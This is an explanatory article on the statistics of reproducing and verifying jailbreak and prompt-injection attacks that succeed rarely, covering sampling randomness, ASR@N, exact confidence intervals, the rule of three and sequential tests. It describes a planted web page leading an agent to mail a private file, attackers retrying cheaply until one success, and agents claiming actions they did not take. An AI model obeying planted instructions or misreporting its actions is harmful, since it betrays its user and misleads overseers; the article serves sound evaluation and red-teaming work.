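# Reproducing and verifying attacks that succeed in about one in a thousand runs of a language model

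## What a one-in-a-thousand attack is and why it matters

A one-in-a-thousand attack is an input that makes a language model, or an agent built on one, break its developer's rules about once in every thousand tries. Language models generate text partly at random, so an unchanged model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next. Because the attack succeeds so rarely, the person who finds it may be unable to show it to anyone else, and a developer who sees it fail a few times has learned very little.

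### How one input leads to many outcomes

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate rule, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

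exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it shifts probability toward the unlikely ones. If one token is a thousand times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is a million times as likely at temperature 0.5 and about 32 times as likely at temperature 2.

Many systems also cut off the unlikely tokens before drawing. The "top-p" rule, for example, keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to cover a fixed share of the probability, often 90%. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that at one point in a story written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, top-p kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. A token that is cut cannot be drawn, so the odds of a rare output depend on the sampler's settings as well as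 on the model. An attack that works once in a thousand tries under some settings may never work under others.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes refusals very likely, but it rarely reduces the probability of every other answer to zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many queries have a small chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, including queries that the model refuses on most attempts. One unlikely token near the start of the answer can be enough, because the model generates everything after it from text that includes that token.

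Outside testers often cannot reduce this variation by lowering the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they switch the model's reasoning off, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation lists an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that setting a temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

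Agents add more random draws. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line. It writes a command, receives the result, and uses it to write the next command, often over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can spread and compound, because each action changes the environment for the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software repairs. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few tokens. For one model, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, but small numerical differences in the computation can change which token that is. In one pair of attempts,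 a slight difference in reasoning at token 94 led to opposite outcomes.

An attack that depends on a chain of steps can easily have a success rate as low as one in a thousand. Suppose an attacker plants instructions on a web page. The attack works only if the agent opens that page, treats the instructions as an order, and carries it out without asking its user. If each step happens one time in ten, given that the earlier ones have happened, the attack works one time in a thousand.

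### Runs, judges and success rates

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions make the agent act for the attacker instead of its user.

A run is one execution of a model or agent on a given input, from a fresh start to the final output or action. A judge decides whether the run counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a simple program that searches the output for refusal phrases. The per-run success rate, written p, is the probability that one fixed attack succeeds in one run against one fixed system. Jones and colleagues call p the elicitation probability of a query, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues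 (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. Each run shows only success or failure, so p can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from many runs.

Published tests mostly report the attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked requests, that the judge counted as successful. The two denominators can give very different numbers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as a fraction of requests, where a request can count as broken if any one of several responses passes the judge. Anthropic divided by the number of attacks when it tested prompt injection against its browser agents. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and 1.4% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards succeeded. That percentage doesn't show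 how many of the environments the attacker broke at least once.

ASR@N makes the number of tries explicit. It is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The security firm Gray Swan, for instance, measured prompt injection after 15 attempts, and The Decoder reported a fall from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. For a single request with a fixed p and independent runs, the chance of at least one success in N runs is

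1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with N, even though the attack itself gets no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) traces a misleading comparison to this effect. An earlier study had reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies the sampler's settings and 31% for one that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The first method picked the best of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one response. With 392 tries, a request with p = 0.01 yields at least one success 98% of the time, and a request with p = 0.001 does so 32% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore poor evidence that either method is better.

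### Two meanings of "0.1% attack success"

A low ASR over many attacks is also ambiguous, and for rare attacks this matters more than the choice of N. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested frontier models with requests disguised by fixed templates, such as ciphers, encodings and role-play. At most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model were confirmed successes, or about a hundred per model. Those successes could be chance results from thousands of weak attacks, or they could come from a few attacks that work every time.

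An average success rate of 0.1% across 1,000 attack texts can come from two extreme cases. Each text could work once in a thousand runs, or one text could work every time while the other 999 never work.

| What the tester or developer does | A thousand weak texts | One strong text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every text once | One success on average; 37% chance of none | Exactly one success |
| Runs a text that succeeded ten more times | No further success, 99% of the time | Ten successes |
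| Picks one text at random and runs it 1,000 times | 63% chance of at least one success | 99.9% chance of none |
| Blocks the text that succeeded | Removes a thousandth of the risk | Removes all of it |

Many benchmarks run every text once. A test of a thousand texts can then produce one success whether one text works reliably or every text works about once in a thousand runs. Rerunning the successful text quickly shows which is the case. To find one strong text, a tester needs many different texts, but one run of each can be enough. To measure a weak text, the tester needs a great many runs of that same text, and running variations of its wording doesn't replace them. Angell and colleagues describe these as two axes of safety evaluation: the distribution of inputs that cause harm and the distribution of outputs for any one input. They observe that existing evaluations mostly explore inputs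 and draw only one or a few outputs for each.

Strong and weak attacks also need different fixes. A developer who learns of one strong text can block it or train against it, then rerun it to check the fix, though a close paraphrase may still work. With a thousand weak texts, blocking any one of them does little. The developer has to lower the probability of failure everywhere, through further training or a check on outputs, or else limit what an agent may do so that a successful attack does less harm. Such a fix is also harder to confirm, because the attack nearly always failed before the fix too.

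Jones and colleagues measure each kind of risk separately. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, the behavior frequency is zero for the thousand weak texts and 0.1% for the collection with one strong text. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once, or 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. This is 63% for the thousand weak texts, even though each one rarely causes a failure by itself.

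Real collections of attacks lie between the extremes, and the success rates within a collection can change while their average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampler configurations and drew 49 responses to each request under each configuration. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. Raising the temperature lowered the rate for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, so the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

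### Reproducing, verifying and estimating

Checking a report of a rare attack involves three separate tasks, though people tend to treat whether the attack is real and whether it can be repeated as one question. Suppose a researcher reports that an agent read a web page and then mailed a private file to a stranger.

Verification means checking whether the reported run was a success. It requires good records of that run but perhaps no new runs. Someone has to check that the page contained what the researcher claims, that the user had not asked for the mail, and that the mail was sent. The last check is easy to skip. Anthropic's guide to agent testing distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent may say it has sent a file when it has not.

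Reproducing an attack means getting it to succeed again in new runs under the reported conditions. Estimating its success rate, p, means finding a value and stating how far off it might be, which requires counting failures as well as successes.

An attack can pass one of these and fail another. A well-documented success remains a success even if ten new runs all fail, as they nearly always will when p = 0.001. A tester may also appear to reproduce a success that was never real, if the judge keeps marking the same kind of harmless output as a success. A single reproduction leaves p almost unknown. Nguyen and colleagues note that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack works.

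Which task matters depends on the decision being made. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, often serves as an "existence proof", for which a verified example is enough. Comparing two models, or a model before and after a repair, requires estimates of how often attacks succeed. Reproduction is central in practice because the recipient of a report usually tries it first, and some bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, only accept attacks that can be reproduced at a minimum rate.

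### From ten tries to a million exposures

Suppose the planted web page has p = 0.001 and agents read it a million times. The expected number of successes is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, give or take about 32 from chance. If the agent's developer hears of the page and tries it ten times, the probability that all ten runs fail is 0.999^10, or 99%. Even a hundred runs would all fail nine times out of ten, so a test with no successes is consistent with a thousand compromised users.

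The calculation assumes that p is the same at every exposure. In practice, users give their agents different tasks and the page reaches the model in different contexts, so 0.001 would be an average over situations, some far more dangerous than others. This doesn't change the expected total, but a developer who tests only one situation may pick a harmless one.

Much smaller rates matter at the largest scale. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, with at least one on about 63% of days. People send language models billions of queries a day, but Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands.

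An attacker who chooses when to try has a further advantage, because one success may be enough. Someone who wants a forbidden set of instructions can discard 999 refusals and keep the one answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that attackers can automate thousands of attempts and run them in parallel. When a request has p = 0.001, the system resists 99.9% of individual runs, but a thousand runs produce at least one success 63% of the time. At an assumed price of one cent per run, those thousand runs cost ten dollars.

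Attackers cannot always retry this freely. A provider can suspend an account that sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times, and a failed prompt injection may alert the user who sees it. The attacker also has to recognise the success among the failures, which is easy when the attack delivers a stolen file but harder when it produces a technical answer that the attacker cannot check.

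## Probability theory: how many runs a reproduction attempt needs

A developer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of reproducing, at least once, an attack that works once in a thousand runs. Measuring the success rate to within about 10% takes about 100,000 runs. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, that the success rate is the same in every run, and that nobody changes the system during the test.

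### The chance of at least one success

The formula given earlier for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, holds if the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of another. Each run then fails with probability 1 − p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and in every other case at least one succeeds. Setting the formula equal to a desired chance c and solving for n gives the number of runs needed:

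n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. A 95% chance then takes about 3/p runs, and a 99% chance about 4.6/p. For p = 0.001 the exact values are:

| Runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,302 | 90% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

An attack ten times as likely to succeed needs about a tenth of the runs. Medical statisticians use the same calculation to plan studies of rare side effects. Bland calculates in *Detecting a single event* that a 90% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 100 trials requires about 229 observations.

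The number of runs needed for the first success follows a geometric distribution, so the first success comes on run k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. For p = 0.001, the average is 1,000 runs but the median is only 693, because a few very long waits raise the average. About one tester in twenty succeeds within 50 runs, and about one in twenty still has no success after 3,000. Past failures don't change the odds, so a tester who has failed 2,000 times still needs another 1,000 runs on average.

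### What failed retries show

A hundred failed runs are weak evidence against a reported success rate of one in a thousand. An attack with that rate fails all hundred runs 90.5% of the time, and an attack that never works fails them every time.

By Bayes' rule, the test result multiplies the odds that the report is right by 0.905, the ratio of the two probabilities. A developer who gave the report a 50% chance of being right should now give it 47.5%. A thousand failures would lower the 50% to 27%, 2,995 to about 5%, and 4,603 to 1%.

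The same hundred failures are strong evidence against a higher success rate. An attack with p = 0.05 would fail all 100 runs only 0.6% of the time, and one with p = 0.1 would do so in about one in 38,000 such tests. A report with a stated rate is therefore much easier to check than one with only the claim that the attack "sometimes works". No number of failures can refute that vaguer claim, because they are always consistent with some smaller p.

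If someone has verified the original success, the per-run success probability p can't have been zero for that system at that time. Failed retries are then evidence about how small p is and whether the developer has recreated the reported conditions.

### Exact intervals for one success or ten

If r of n runs succeed, the natural estimate of p is r/n, and a confidence interval gives a range around it. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, defined the limits so that the interval should contain the true p in a specified percentage of repeated samples, such as 95%.

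The usual textbook interval, also known as the Wald interval, borrows the bell curve of the normal distribution. With p̂ = r/n, it runs from

p̂ − 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to p̂ + 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For one success in 1,000 runs, the normal-approximation 95% interval is −0.10% to 0.30%, but a success rate can't be negative. MIT's course handout *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) points out that with no successes, both ends of the interval are zero, as if the test had proved that the event never happens. At p = 0.001, 37% of thousand-run tests have no successes, so this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

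More runs don't always make the interval more reliable. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that for p = 0.005, the interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time at 591 runs but 79.2% of the time at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 runs, the interval computed from a single success ends just below 0.005, and about 15% of tests have exactly one success. For p = 0.001, the same drop occurs at 2,960 runs, close to the number a careful tester would choose.

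When the number of runs n is large and np is small, where p is the chance of success per run, the number of successes approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. A bell curve fits poorly here because the distribution is so lopsided. For 1,000 runs at p = 0.001, the mean is 1, and the chances are 37% for no successes, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the bell curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

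C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the value of p at which r or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which r or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%.

Take one success in 1,000 runs. At the lower limit, the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, so 1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025 and p = 0.0025%. At the upper limit, the chances of no success and of exactly one add up to 2.5%:

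(1 − p)^1000 + 1000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.025.

If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as one in 40,000 or as high as one in 180 (0.56%). These are the limits of the exact 95% confidence interval.

| Result | Estimate r/n | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 220 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% | 3.8 |
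| 100 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.081% to 0.12% | 1.5 |

All three results give the same estimate, but only the second and third say much about the rate.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. However, this guarantee makes the interval wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which also relies on the normal approximation but applies it at the ends of the interval instead of at the estimate.

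For rare attacks, though, guaranteed coverage is worth having. When the true success rate p is near 0.1765/n, where n is the number of runs, the 95% Wilson interval contains p only about 84% of the time. For an attack with p = 0.001, this happens at about 176 runs, a plausible size for a retest. Roughly 16% of such retests include at least one success, and the resulting interval lies entirely above the true rate. Brown and colleagues give a modified Wilson interval that corrects this.

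### No successes in n runs

When every run fails, the lower limit is zero and only the upper confidence bound is of interest. This is the highest p still compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, it is the p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p, the bound is

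p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand to warn surgeons about small studies. Published series of keyhole operations had recorded no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

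For a reported attack, 100 failures with no successes put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3%, and 1,000 put it at 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 failures. The same number appears in the first table because the equation is the same. An attack with p = 0.001 would succeed at least once in 2,995 runs 95% of the time, so 2,995 failures with no successes rule out any higher success rate at 95% confidence.

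Some published bounds are higher because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow 2.5% for error at each end. Bland gives an upper bound of 0.37% for no events in 1,000 cases. By the same method, a bound of 0.1% requires 3,688 runs with no successes. A tester should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before the test. The MIT handout shows that planning a two-sided interval and switching to the one-sided bound after seeing zero successes can reduce coverage below the stated confidence level. In its example, with 20 trials, an interval meant to be right at least 99% of the time is right only 98.7% of the time for some values of p.

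Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against another misreading, that three is a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. The rule bounds only the rate, and the number of successes varies around its expected value. If p is 3/n, another n runs will produce more than three successes about 35% of the time.

The rule also helps interpret published scores of zero. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to resist prompt injection and tested it on WASP, a set of attacks on web-browsing agents. The share of attacks that fully succeeded fell from 2.4% to 0%. The other WASP percentages they report, such as 1.2%, 7.1% and 20.2%, all fit a test of 84 attacked tasks, which would make 2.4% two successes. No successes in 84 gives an upper bound of 3.5%, which is higher than the undefended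 model's score. Even if the training had no effect, a model with a 2.4% rate would score zero 13% of the time. An intermediate measure in the same benchmark fell from 20.2% to 1.2%, which is better evidence that the training helped.

### Counting successes instead of runs

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of successes. In n runs the expected number is np, and for small p the standard deviation is about √(np). Dividing one by the other gives the relative error:

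√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

With four expected successes, the estimated success rate has a relative error (one standard deviation) of 50%. The error falls to 20% with 25 expected successes and 10% with 100, where the 95% interval reaches roughly 20% to either side of the estimate. At p = 0.001, 100 successes take about 100,000 runs. At one cent per run, as assumed earlier, those runs would cost $1,000, compared with about $30 for 3,000 runs that aim only to reproduce the attack.

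The biologist J. B. S. Haldane met the same problem when counting blood cells. He explained in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) that a count of 1,000 cells gives 20 ± 1.3% for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require. For a rare type, the same count gives 1 ± 0.31%, which is hard to tell apart from 2%.

Haldane proposed fixing the number of successes and letting the number of trials vary, a method now called inverse sampling. A tester might decide in advance to stop at the tenth success. That takes about 1,000 runs if p = 0.01 and about 10,000 if p = 0.001, and the relative error is about the same in both cases. No fixed number of runs achieves a set relative accuracy for every p. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) makes this point for the odds p/(1 − p), which nearly equal p for rare events.

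Stopping at a success makes the plain ratio r/n slightly too high on average, because the last run is always a success. The unbiased estimate, in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), is

(r − 1)/(n − 1).

The correction is small with ten successes but large with one. Someone who retries an attack until it works and then stops has done inverse sampling with r = 1. If the attack worked on the 40th try, they might report a rate of one in 40. For a true p of 0.001, such reports would average 0.69%, about seven times too high. The bias is worse if people give up after 100 failures, since anyone who does report a success then estimates at least 1%. Haldane's formula can't correct this because it always returns zero for a single success. The tester has to continue to at least a second success, or run a new test and leave the original success out of the count.

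Inverse sampling never ends if the attack never works, so in practice the test also needs a limit on the number of runs. A tester who wants to stop whenever the results look convincing needs a sequential test, which controls error rates even when testing stops early.

### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about p before the test. For success-or-failure data the convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). It carries about as much information as a successes in a + b earlier runs. After r successes in n new runs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

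Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

Its mean, (a + r)/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next run succeeds.

Suppose one tester starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of p as equally likely. Another uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common alternative for people who want to assume little. A third has seen similar attacks succeed about once in 10,000 runs and uses Beta(1, 9999). Their estimates after the test would be:

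| Result | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Prior from similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.100% | 0.050% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.200% | 0.150% | 0.018% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.110% | 0.105% | 0.055% |
| 100 in 100,000 | 0.101% | 0.100% | 0.092% |

When a test produces zero or one success, the highest of the three testers' estimates is 11 times the lowest, so the estimate depends more on the choice of prior than on the test result. With 100 successes, the three estimates are nearly the same.

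Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show the same sensitivity with a medical example. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the old agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior centred on the old agent's rate gives 0.11%. They argue that a supposedly neutral prior is a poor choice in such cases, because the common ones imply an even chance that p is above 50%, which nobody believes. The same objection applies to an attack that is already known to fail nearly every time. A prior based on similar attacks is more sensible, but a developer who wants to dismiss a report can choose a very low one, so the write-up should state the prior and the raw counts.

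Winkler and colleagues also warn that using an upper bound to be cautious can backfire. Suppose a developer sees one success in 1,000 runs and plans a reproduction attempt using the upper limit of 0.56%. About 530 runs would then seem enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. If p is really 0.001, the chance is only 41%, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the attack has stopped working. Using the upper limit is cautious when estimating how many users an attack could harm, but planning a test cautiously means using a low value of p.

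### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that runs are independent and have the same p. The bounds can fail completely when runs share a hidden condition. Suppose an attack works only when a search tool has stored a particular page, and the stored pages change only between test sessions. One session in a hundred has the page, and in those sessions the attack succeeds in one run out of ten, so the average success rate is 0.001.

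A tester who does 10,000 runs in a single session will see no successes 99% of the time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.03%, which is less than a third of the true average. The bound is therefore wrong 99% of the time, although it is meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time. If each of the 10,000 runs had its own session, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 0.005%. The strength of the evidence depends much more on the number of sessions than on the number of runs.

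*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) gives a similar example in which an agent must complete two steps and keeps its progress after the first. Each step has a 0.001 chance of success. The chance that two attempts complete the task is one in a million if the steps are independent, but one in a thousand if a single hidden condition decides both.

Saved progress can also make a low per-run success rate misleading. The planted web page described earlier had three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, for a p of 0.001. If every failure sends the attack back to the beginning, it has less than a 3% chance of finishing within 30 attempts at individual steps. If the agent saves each completed step, for example in a memory file that later sessions read, the attack needs only three successes in those 30 attempts, and its chance rises to 59%. For a task with four steps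 and ten failed attempts at each, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify at 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 further attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only 10 if they erase none.

Differences in p from run to run matter less as long as the runs stay independent. The chance that all n runs fail is then the product of the separate values of 1 − p, which is never greater than (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average p over those runs. The rule of three therefore still bounds that average, but it doesn't bound p for the next run. Suppose the attack can't work at all during the first 900 runs, and then an update to the model raises p to 0.01 for the last 100. There is a 37% chance that all 1,000 runs fail. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.3%, even though the attack now has a 1% chance of succeeding in each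 run.

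## Statistical tests for stopping early and for checking a fix

A test with a fixed number of runs keeps its stated error rate only if the tester sets that number in advance and decides only after the last run. People who test rare attacks rarely want to do this, because every run costs money and an early success seems conclusive. Sequential tests let them stop early at a small extra cost. Checking a fix is still expensive, because it means comparing two rates that are both close to zero.

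### Why watching the results spoils a fixed-size test

Suppose a developer wants to show at 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 runs without a success. The attack succeeds on run 1,200. The developer then recalculates the upper confidence bound after every run and plans to stop as soon as it reaches 0.1%. The bound reaches 0.1% at about run 4,740 if the attack doesn't succeed again, and at about run 6,290 if it succeeds once more.

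If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, a fixed-size test of any one of these lengths has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the attack. If the developer is willing to stop at any of them, that chance rises to 12% over 10,000 runs. Restarting has a similar effect. If the developer blames the success on a faulty setup and allows up to three fresh tests of 2,995 runs, there is a 14% chance that one of them has no successes.

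*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests, where a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions perform equally. If they do perform equally, someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 5% will always end up declaring a difference that doesn't exist. With 10,000 observations, the false alarm rate can already be more than double the intended rate.

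Simulations also show that repeated checking raises the false alarm rate. In *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021) gave two groups the same 10% success rate and applied Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison, after every new pair of observations. The false alarm rate rose quickly over the 1,000 pairs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports severely inflated false alarm rates in simulated surveys checked after every ten respondents, while a test built for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%. Repeated checking is common in research. Turner and colleagues cite a questionnaire in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

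### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that compares two specific rates and stops once the results favour one of them strongly enough. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an attack works about once in 10,000 runs (p₀ = 0.0001) or once in 1,000 (p₁ = 0.001). After n runs with r successes, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) uses the score

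r ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the results are at the high rate than at the low one. The tester continues until the score reaches one of two limits, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives as

ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)).

Here α is the acceptable chance of choosing the high rate when the low one is true, and β is the acceptable chance of the opposite error. With both at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. Each success adds ln 10, or 2.30, and each failure subtracts 0.0009.

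| Successes so far | Choose the low rate after | Choose the high rate if the latest success came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 failures | – |
| 1 | 5,827 failures | never |
| 2 | 8,384 failures | run 1,846 |
| 3 | 10,941 failures | run 4,404 |

One success is never enough to accept the high rate, because it adds only 2.30 to the log-likelihood ratio and the threshold is 2.94. Two are enough if they come within 1,846 runs. If the attack never works, the test ends after 3,270 runs. On average, the test takes about 4,200 runs when the true rate is 0.0001 and about 2,500 when it is 0.001. A fixed-size test with both errors below 5% takes about 6,300 runs, and the result is the high rate if there are at least three successes.

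*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) reports that Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer runs on average than this one, at either of the two attack success rates being compared. But the usual limits are approximate and guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. In this example, the test misses an attack with p = 0.001 slightly more than 5% of the time and raises a false alarm a little over 2% of the time.

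The inaccuracy comes from overshoot. A second success can take the score from 2.0 to 4.3, far past the limit, and the test doesn't use the excess evidence. Overshoot is worse for rare events because each success moves the score so far. Limits of ±ln 20, or about ±3.00, keep both error rates below 5% and add only 57 runs to a clean test. Fischer and Ramdas also adjust the score to use the excess, and their version never stops later than the one with these wider limits.

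If the true rate is 0.0004, the SPRT still ends by accepting either 0.0001 or 0.001. Accepting 0.0001 means only that the results fit that rate better than 0.001. An attack with a rate of 0.0001 still succeeds about 100 times in a million exposures.

### E-values and confidence sequences

With the SPRT, a tester has to choose a stopping rule at the start. E-values let a tester stop for any reason, including an exhausted budget, and resume later. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Formally, an e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) derives the test from this definition. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value has at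 most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a tester who rejects at 20 will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

To test the hypothesis that an attack still succeeds in at least 1 in 1,000 runs, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 0.0001. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each success multiplies it by 0.1. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every run, and reject the hypothesis if the stake reaches 20, without raising the error rate above 5%.

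This bet reaches 20 after 3,327 clean runs, 11% more than the fixed-size test needs. If the attack succeeds once, the bet needs 5,884 clean runs, while a fixed-size test that allows one success needs about 4,740 runs. A tester could instead bet that the attack never works. That stake reaches 20 after 2,995 clean runs, but a single success reduces it to zero permanently.

No valid test can reach the same conclusion from fewer clean runs on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a lower bound for records with no successes, which also covers tests with adaptive stopping. For one attempt at a one-step attack, the bound is about 2,995 runs. Stopping early saves runs only when successes appear and the tester can give up on clearing the attack. The researchers also warn that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation. A tester who bets on zero, sees a success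 and then applies the other bet to the same runs has no guaranteed error rate.

A confidence sequence is an interval for p, built from the bets, that the tester updates after every run. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, require the probability that the interval ever excludes the true value to stay below a set level, such as 5%. An ordinary confidence interval gives that guarantee only for a single number of runs fixed in advance. To build the sequence at the 5% level, the tester bets against every possible value of p and keeps the values against which the stake has not yet reached 20.

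The cost depends heavily on the bets:

| Method | Clean runs until the upper limit reaches 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 2,995 |
| E-value, betting on a rate of 0.0001 | 3,327 |
| Confidence sequence, bets spread evenly over all rates | about 12,400 |
| Confidence sequence, general-purpose width formula | about 3.4 million |

The general-purpose formula comes from *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes sampling a model's answers to one prompt until the share that break a rule is clearly above or below a limit. After n answers, the interval extends

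√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

to either side of the observed share, where δ is the acceptable error. With a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05, about 300 clean answers are enough. At 0.1% the formula becomes impractical because it allows for as much random variation as a coin toss has, and a rare event varies far less.

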